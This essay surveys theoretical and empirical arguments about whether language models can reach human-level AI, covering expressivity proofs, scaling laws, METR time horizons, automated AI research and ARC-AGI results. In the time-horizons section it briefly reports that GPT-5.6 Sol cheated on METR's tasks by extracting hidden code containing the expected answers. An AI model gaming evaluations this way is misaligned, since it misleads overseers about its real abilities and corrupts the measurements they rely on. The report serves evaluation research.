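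One task is to work out the final order of five cups from a long written list of swaps, such as "swap the first and fourth". No fixed transformer can do this correctly in one pass for lists of every length, assuming a conjecture that most specialists believe but nobody has proved. But a transformer can write down the order after each swap, as a person would, and each new line then depends only on the previous line and one swap.

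Merrill and Sabharwal measured how much the written steps add in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). For an input of length n, and with some technical assumptions about the network's layers, they found:

| Steps written before answering | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only what fixed-depth circuits can |
| About log n | Slightly more |
| In proportion to n | Any task that means tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of the cups |
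| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

So the restriction applies to a transformer that must answer at once, and step-by-step output largely removes it. These results still show only that suitable parameters exist. A problem that needs a trillion written steps also remains out of reach in practice.

Arguments against LLMs that seem to be about what they can represent are often about what they can learn. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts a dozen or so well-known arguments by the kind of limit each implies. He reads LeCun's case for world models as a claim that LLMs can't learn such models from text, since a large enough network could presumably represent one. The comparison of LLMs to n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words,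 is about representation. An n-gram model cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length, but this limit doesn't carry over to LLMs because they are a different kind of model.

Confusing the two kinds of claim has led to bad predictions. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller saw GPT-2 fail to complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that no pure language model could solve the problem. Within months, GPT-3 could do small sums. Guerzhoy suggests that GPT-2 had not yet learned arithmetic, and that its mistakes made it look like an n-gram model.

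### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough* (2021), the leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as helping an agent maximise reward in its environment. Their example is a squirrel trying to get as much food as possible. To do that well, it has to recognise nuts, control its body, remember where it buried the nuts and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Nobody has to specify these abilities separately, because they all help to maximise the same reward. The researchers conjecture that a sufficiently powerful reinforcement learner in a rich enough environment would develop general intelligence in the same way.

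Published criticism has focused on whether one number can express everything an agent should want. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that agents often have conflicting aims, and that combining them into a single score loses information the agent needs. David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some simple tasks have no suitable reward if it depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a designer wants a robot always to turn the same way, left or right, and doesn't care which. If such a reward gives "always left" and "always right" the highest possible score, a mixture of the two scores just as high.

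These limits on specifying tasks matter to anyone who wants an AI system to pursue the right goals. They count less against the conjecture about intelligence, which requires only one reward that leads to general intelligence, not a reward for every task.

A larger difficulty is the phrase "sufficiently powerful". The squirrel example describes the best possible reward-maximiser, and a real learner may never get close to that. If a reward comes only after 40 correct choices in a row between two options, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no guarantee about how much experience their agents would need. Evolution is also a mixed precedent. Natural selection has rewarded survival and reproduction in a very rich environment for billions of years, and it has produced millions of species without human-level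 intelligence. At most, then, the paper shows that a goal as simple as reward could be compatible with general intelligence.

The argument from reward also gives little reason to prefer reinforcement learning to LLMs, because the same argument can be made for prediction. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that a model able to predict the name of the murderer at the end of a detective novel must have understood the plot. Both arguments are about what perfect performance would require, and they include no estimate of how close training would come to it or how much that training would cost.

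### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Some cognitive scientists claim that any method of creating human-level AI would require an infeasible amount of computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues present what they call a formal proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. Roughly, a problem is intractable if no method can solve every case of it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

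Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has better conditions than any real laboratory. She can draw unlimited, error-free samples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that acts as people do slightly more often than chance, and her method only has to find one some of the time. If there are two possible behaviours and only one is human-like, chance is 50%, and 50.1% could be good enough when a situation takes 1,000 bits to describe. They call this problem AI-by-Learning.

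Their proof depends on a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with people. A solver receives samples that pair a string of bits x with a single bit y. It also gets a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions about computation. The rest of the argument is a proof by contradiction:

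1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method, M, that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give M the samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Repeat the whole procedure many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect short program exists, M will almost certainly produce one that beats chance in at least one of the runs. If none exists, no short program can beat chance by a useful margin.
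5. The best program's score therefore settles the Perfect-vs-Chance problem quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So M cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that today's systems are "decoys".

The problem is in step 2. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, a rebuttal since published in the same journal, observes that M only had to work on human behaviour. The proof uses data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, and M might well fail on such data. Human behaviour is highly structured, and a learner can exploit that structure. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. If M has to work on every distribution, as the appendix to the original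 paper requires, the theorem is sound, but it shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing "AGI" in it with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that this task is intractable too, but neural networks have been doing it since 2012. A similar substitution would imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than average.

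A defender of the proof could answer that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary, because a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, and some algorithms, such as those used in encryption, have outputs that nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy doubts that this saves the proof. If the data include what the person wrote on the paper, learning may become much easier. If they don't, the task is unnatural, like guessing the output of a secret code without the key, which people can't do either. He doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, and it could still turn out not to be.

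The argument would still have two other gaps if someone repaired step 2. First, intractability describes how the computation needed for learning grows as situations become more complex. It doesn't establish the level of complexity at which learning becomes impossible, so it implies nothing about the next few decades. Second, Dr Ingenia has to imitate people, whereas human-level AI has to do the work that people do. For example, a program that learns chess by playing against itself can beat every human player without choosing the moves a human would choose.

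In his taxonomy, Guerzhoy also argues against claims of this kind from the existence of people. If physical processes cannot tractably produce beings with human-level language, then either human beings are an exponentially unlikely accident or the assumptions behind the intractability results are false. His own rebuttal shows why this goes too far. A class of problems can be intractable even if particular cases are easy, and the case evolution solved may have been an easy one. Evolution also took billions of years and did not depend on learning from samples of human behaviour.

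### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue more broadly that no machine of any kind will ever achieve AGI. Their 2026 paper restates the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. It starts from the premise that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. They consider a human being in a natural and social environment to be a complex system, by which they mean one that keeps evolving, depends heavily on context and has no stable set of possible states. Because they think mathematics can model such systems only partially, they conclude that nobody will obtain a model that reproduces the behaviour of the whole, however fast computers become.

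The formal part concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories, so anyone who watches for long enough learns what to expect. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble, taken from the physicist Ole Peters, that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the starting sum, while the typical player has about half a percent of that sum left.

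Machine learning can guarantee good performance on new data only if the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so new data will always come from a different distribution. If so, a model can score very well in training and tests and still fail when conditions change.

The gamble itself shows that this inference is too quick. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the rule that produces it never changes, and anyone could learn that rule from a few hundred rounds. A player who knew it could even profit by staking only a quarter of their wealth each round, which turns the typical loss of 5% per round into a typical gain of about 0.6%. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems because those systems lack such regularity. In that case, the lack of regularity rather than non-ergodicity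 would defeat a learner, and they would need to show that human environments have too little regularity to support intelligent behaviour.

Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They are also strict materialists, so on their own view a finite physical system can cope with a world that nobody can model completely. They could reply that a machine would need a model of the brain instead of a model of the world. But evolution produced the brain without a model of one, and engineers train LLMs to write essays without having equations for essay writing. Non-ergodicity alone doesn't show that a training process could never arrive at whatever the brain does.

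A narrower version of their worry is much harder to dismiss. If the world keeps changing, a system whose parameters stay fixed after training will gradually become out of date, and keeping notes or searching the web may or may not make up for it. That would be a reason to want continual learning.

### Which results separate the approaches

Guerzhoy's substitution works as a general test. If a theoretical argument is equally valid when someone replaces one approach's name with another's, its likelihood ratio between the two is about 1. The existence of the brain, universal approximation, the intractability proof and the full claim that machines cannot handle complex systems all fail to distinguish LLMs from world models or from learning by experience. The results that do distinguish between approaches are narrower and concern particular architectures and training methods.

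A traditional recurrent network, which updates an internal state after each item it reads, can solve the cup problem for any number of swaps in a single pass. State-space models, a newer rival to the transformer, also carry a state forward as they read. But Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that the common versions, including Mamba, have much the same limit as transformers. The difference between architectures may be small in practice, because a network can combine swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so ten rounds are enough for about 1,000 swaps. Large transformers have many more than ten layers, although they may not learn this method in training.

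Gradient descent fails on the lamp puzzle when the examples show only the switches and the lamp. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua showed in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2023) that such puzzles become learnable when the examples include intermediate results, such as a running tally over the chosen switches. The tally helps because it more or less reveals the answer. Human writing is full of intermediate results, in proofs, worked exercises and commented programs, so learning from text has a theoretical advantage over learning only from final outcomes. This advantage doesn't extend to skills whose steps people never write down, such as catching a ball, which are the skills LeCun emphasises.

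For LLMs, these results are evidence against the claim that scaling alone suffices, at least if the model has to answer in one pass. They barely affect the claim that scaling plus incremental changes suffices, because laboratories already have models write out intermediate steps, which removes the known limit on what a transformer can compute. Whether current training methods find the needed behaviour from the available data is still an open question, and it currently has not been proved either way for anything as complicated as human cognitive work.

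## Extrapolation from measured trends

Researchers have not settled in theory whether training will find what human-level work requires, so many argue from measured progress instead. They plot a quantity against time or computation, see a regular curve, and extend it to a point where they expect human-level AI. This argument supports an approach only if the curve continues that far, the chosen point corresponds to human-level ability, and the approach that produced the curve so far also produces the rest of it.

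The premise about the approach gets the least attention. Computation has become cheaper fairly steadily for over a century, while engineers moved from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Someone who correctly extrapolated that trend in 1950 would still have been wrong to conclude that vacuum tubes were sufficient to continue it. Trends in AI are ambiguous in the same way, since a curve from GPT-2 to today's agents already spans the change from pure text prediction to reinforcement learning.

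### The Chinchilla scaling law

Scaling laws are the most precise trends in AI. The simple version relates a model's error to the computation spent on training. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effect of a model's size from the effect of its data. They trained over 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted the results to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

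L is the loss, the natural logarithm of the perplexity. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite text, because nobody can predict writing perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

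They then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the two extra terms shrink to 0.04 and 0.09, and L falls to about 1.81. Perplexity falls from about 6.9 to 6.1. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so this improvement requires a hundred times as much computation. The part of the loss that scaling can remove, L − E, halves from 0.25 to 0.12, and another hundredfold increase in computation would roughly halve it again.

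The formula is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows how a trend can succeed and fail. A 2020 law from OpenAI fitted its data well but misdirected some very expensive projects, leading developers to build very large models and train them on relatively little text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the 2020 researchers had extrapolated from the early part of many training runs, which biased their conclusions towards larger models. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20. They predicted that, for Gopher's compute budget, a model a quarter of the size trained on four times the text would do better, and Chinchilla confirmed this.

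Later researchers found problems with the new law too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of the data from the original paper's figures and found that the published constants were inconsistent with that paper's other results. The refit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. It predicts a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the model with ten times the parameters and training data. The original prediction for that larger model, 1.81, is slightly below E, the minimum possible loss, so according to the refit no amount of scaling would reach it.

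Other papers find limits to how far the formula applies. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that the best model size for Gopher's compute budget is 40 billion parameters by one dataset and method and 73 billion by another. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that models keep improving when trained on far more text than usual, but more slowly than the formula predicts. The rule that model size and data should grow together has held up much better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes this to α and β being nearly equal. That rule helps a laboratory plan its next model, but an argument about performance at much larger scales depends more on the floor, for which the two fits give different values.

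### Falling error is not a measure of ability

Even a perfect scaling law would predict only loss. The fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 does not show whether the larger model could write a proof or manage a project.

The best public data on this are in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which proposes perplexity as a common measure. The essay reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of data they had not trained on. The data come from OpenAI's own code, so the numbers aren't comparable with Chinchilla's.

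| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | A model from 2026 | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Unknown |

Pachocki acknowledges that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which level. OpenAI expects important new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. So the right-hand column records which abilities appeared at each level, and nobody can yet use it to predict which level corresponds to human-level AI.

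In the same data, ability grew while loss hardly changed, so an observer tracking only loss would have missed the improvement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He concludes that most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from the training that follows text prediction, particularly reinforcement learning for reasoning.

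Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until about February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computation. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts that explanation. If the acceleration is real, it supports the LLM approach but weakens the case for relying on extrapolation, since a straight line through the 2022–2025 data would have badly underestimated what the approach could do.

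### The direct approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI tried to connect loss to ability. Their "direct approach" uses a model's loss to estimate how well it imitates human text, and infers its ability from that. They imagine a judge who reads a text token by token and must decide whether a person or a model wrote it. If the judge knows each token's exact probability in either case, each token moves the logarithm of the odds towards the right answer by about L − E on average.

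For Chinchilla, L − E is about 0.25, so each token gives the judge about 0.25 units of evidence on average. The judge needs about 3 units to reach odds of 20 to 1 (ln 20 ≈ 3), which takes only about 12 tokens. To keep the judge below those odds for a whole scientific paper of 10,000 tokens, a model would need an L − E of 0.0003. Its papers would then be almost indistinguishable from a scientist's, and Barnett and Besiroglu infer that it could do the scientist's work in writing. The scaling law can be used to calculate how much computation is needed to reach that loss.

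Real people are much worse judges than this ideal one, so they need more text, and the model can be less accurate. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this with a slowdown factor. The table gives the training operations needed for the 10,000-token paper, using a hypothetical factor of 50 and each of the two sets of Chinchilla constants. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations.

| Judge | Original 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
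|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 5 × 10^42 | 10^39 |
| Needs 50 times as much text | 4 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^29 |

The answers span 13 orders of magnitude. Switching between two fits of largely the same experiments changes the answer by a factor of more than 100 even in the lower row. The method is sensitive because it depends on the tiny difference between L and E, and the two fits give different values for E.

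The direct approach still has an advantage over most arguments from trends, because it is specifically an argument that scaling text prediction is enough. It also gives something like an upper limit on the computation needed, since a system could do a scientist's work without imitating the scientist's prose. But the lowest figure in the table requires the scaling law to hold up to half a million times Chinchilla's computation. At 20 tokens per parameter, it also requires about 1,000 trillion tokens of text, roughly 700 times what Chinchilla used. Many forecasters expect good public text to run out by 2032.

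The inference from imitating a paper to being able to do the work behind it is also doubtful. A scientific paper reports experiments that somebody carried out, but a model could invent plausible results, and the judge could not detect this from the text. The objection is much weaker for a mathematical proof, because nearly all the work is in the text.

### Biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now at METR, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with that year's methods, without using the loss. By transformative, she meant having an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She based her estimates on biology and gave each a probability.

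| Hypothesis about the computation needed | Probability |
|---|---|
| About what a human brain does while growing up, with an allowance for less efficient training | 5% |
| Enough to train a brain-sized network on tasks that last seconds or minutes | 20% |
| The same, for tasks that last hours or days | 30% |
| The same, for tasks that last months or years | 15% |
| Enough to train a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
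| About what all animals' nervous systems did during evolution | 10% |
| None of these | 10% |

A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs 10^24 in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra put the total for evolution at about 10^41. She then projected how quickly computation would become cheaper, algorithms improve and budgets grow, and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

The last row is her allowance for the framework being wrong, in which case a system might need more computation than any of the anchors implies. This probability bears directly on whether the approach suffices, and the biology does not determine it. A reader who thinks deep learning probably lacks something essential could accept every brain estimate and still put 50% in that row. The chance of success by 2050 would then fall from 50% to about 28% (0.50 × 0.50/0.90). Her calculation assumes a high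 probability that deep learning is sufficient and estimates when it will succeed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and expected human-level machines by about 2010. Cotra's range is wide enough to remain plausible despite much of this criticism, but its width also makes it hard to test. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the raw figure for a human life. GPT-4 was not human-level, which counts against taking the lifetime anchor literally, though Cotra had given even her adjusted version a weight of only 5%.

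### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures ability more directly. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve relating the probability of success to the time humans take. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a human two hours.

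*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates for recent models are shorter:

| Estimate | Models released since | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original paper, 2025 | 2019 | About 7 months |
| METR's update of January 2026 | 2023 | 131 days |
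| METR's update of January 2026 | 2024 | 89 days |
| METR's results file, with models up to April 2026 | 2019 | About 188 days |
| METR's results file, with models up to April 2026 | 2023 | About 129 days |

The figures in the results file come from a chart by the writer Dror Poleg. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. This change is small relative to the trend, because horizons that double every 89 days make up a 20% reduction in about a month.

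*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a LessWrong user, supports the same distinction between the slope and the level. Allowing for uncertainty in the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the doubling time could be wrong too.

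By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's existing tasks to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached that level. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested in the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

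Even perfect measurements would be poor evidence about whether the approach will stall, because growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first. If one curve doubles for ever and another starts out the same but levels off at 1,000 hours (about six months of full-time work), the second will have reached 15 hours and 45 minutes when the first reaches 16 hours. No test of AI can detect a difference that small, so the likelihood ratio between the two curves is almost exactly 1. METR prefers an exponential because it has seen no sign of slowing, and it points out that fitting a levelling curve to the early part can put the ceiling almost anywhere. The absence of slowing so far is a sound reason to expect another doubling, but it only weakly supports expecting ten more.

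METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, since they are self-contained and have results a program can score. They come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, and it found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. In November 2026 it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on checkable work was still exponential. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

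Data from inside the laboratories show a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task. An expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as a shorter task when the expert is timed. Naam also argues that the horizon on real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, benchmarks overstate how fast the horizon grows as well as how long it is, and the error in growth rate is a more serious problem for extrapolation.

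The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, in line with METR's recent figures. This agreement is weak confirmation, because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can score and could easily be wrong together.

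### Automating the search for a successor

LLMs could lead to human-level AI indirectly if they automate enough AI research to find their successor. This could work even if LLMs lack an ability that no amount of scaling would supply.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index in which its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when leading, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, by OpenAI's own assessment, can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction.

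OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration*, is more informative because it breaks the work down. It estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Staff told OpenAI that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 still came mostly from people, although one specialist in initial training credited an agent with important suggestions. Another thought he was still better than the agents at choosing ideas but was not at all sure how long that would last.

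When AI makes researchers more productive, progress accelerates only if their productivity grows faster than the research effort each new generation of models takes. Suppose each generation takes 50% more effort than the one before but makes researchers twice as productive. If one generation takes 12 months, the next takes 9 (12 × 1.5/2) and the one after that 6.75, so progress accelerates. If each generation makes researchers only 20% more productive, the generations take 12, 15 and 18.75 months, so progress slows even though AI helps at every stage.

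Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors build a set of such models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In a note for METR (2026), two of them write that the least certain quantity is the extent to which better models speed up the discovery of better algorithms. Shortages of data, computation or experiments could end an acceleration early, but the two don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They call their numerical estimates "very loose".

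In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version was less definite, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. After eleven weeks of work at the company, METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's public statement in August that the pace had not doubled therefore looks out of date, and it may not have been quite right at the time.

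METR's conclusion is uncertain. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question.

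Individual productivity is a poor guide to how fast a company moves overall. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, and the company as a whole had sped up about twofold. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for training runs and decide what to try.

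Most of this acceleration is in improving LLMs on well-defined tasks. Finding a successor to LLMs would also require recognising that a promising but still inferior idea deserves years of work. Benchmarks are little help here, because a new approach usually scores worse than the old one at first. Of the evidence so far, METR's request for new evaluations comes closest to testing this judgement, and the models did badly on it.

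A hypothetical example shows how much the argument can add. Suppose LLMs have a 30% chance of reaching human level directly and, if they don't, a 50% chance of automating most AI research, which would then have a 60% chance of finding an approach that works. The overall chance of reaching human level is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 51%, but the chance that LLMs themselves suffice is still 30%.

The 50% is also probably too high. It applies only to worlds where LLMs lack something essential, and whatever they lack may be what they would need to invent a replacement. If the chance that they automate research in those worlds is 20%, the total falls to 38%.

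## Experiments on the claimed limits of language models

An approach's success at a task is stronger evidence than further progress along an existing trend if informed critics had said beforehand that the approach could not do that task, and if the system didn't pass by a shortcut. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, started in 2019.

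### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing when they compared programs with people at tasks such as chess. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, so the skill is a sign of general intelligence. A chess program may have no such ability, because its developers can "buy" any level of skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, his measure is roughly

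difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over all the tasks in question. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same standard at a game, one after 20 rounds and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent.

Chollet designed his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to keep both terms in the denominator small. Each puzzle has about three worked examples, each a pair of coloured grids, an input and an output. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new input. In one puzzle, the input contains several kinds of object, and the answer is the kind that appears most often. In another, a red shape slides until it touches a blue one. The test-taker has to build the output grid from scratch, choosing its size and getting every cell right.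 Each puzzle is unique and requires only knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which Chollet considers close to innate.

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a million-dollar prize for solving the test. In *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, an interview published by Patel, Chollet called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. (The better-known phrase "dead end" comes from a Freethink headline, *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*.) He described an LLM as a huge curve fitted to its training data. He argued that it can retrieve a stored solution template and fill in new values, but can't assemble a new program when no template fits. In his view, scaling adds templates, which increases skill without increasing intelligence, and no set of templates will ever be enough because the world keeps changing.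 He wanted a system that searches through possible programs, using a neural network to guide which ones it tries.

Patel asked Chollet what would change his mind. Chollet said he would need to see many cases of a model adapting on the fly to a task that was truly new to it. He doubted that an LLM would reach 80% on ARC within a year. If one did, he said, LLMs would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI, provided nobody had trained the model to anticipate the test puzzles.

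### Scores on three versions

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 six months later. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet reported that o3 scored 75.7% within the prize's computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. He called the result surprising and important, and said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no GPT model had before. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, which the rules allow. The cheaper version OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only 53% at its medium setting. Much of the announced result therefore depended on an expensive configuration.

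ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, released a second version in 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) keeps the grids but makes the rules harder to find. According to The Decoder, solvers have to interpret symbols, combine several rules and notice when the context changes which rule applies.

The third version, from March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games with no instructions. A player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is (human actions / AI actions)², capped at 1. A system that needs ten times as many actions as a person therefore gets 1% for that level. Scores on this version aren't comparable with those on the first two.

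| Date | Version | Best or notable score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First | 0% | GPT-3 |
| 2024 | First | 5% | GPT-4o |
| December 2024 | First | 75.7% (87.5% with more computation) | o3, before release |
| May 2025 | Second | 3.0% | Best at the time |
| July 2026 | Second | 92.5% | Best verified by ARC Prize |
| March 2026 | Third | 0.50% | Claude Opus 4.6, as rescored |
| July 2026 | Third | 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
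| July 2026 | Third | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 |
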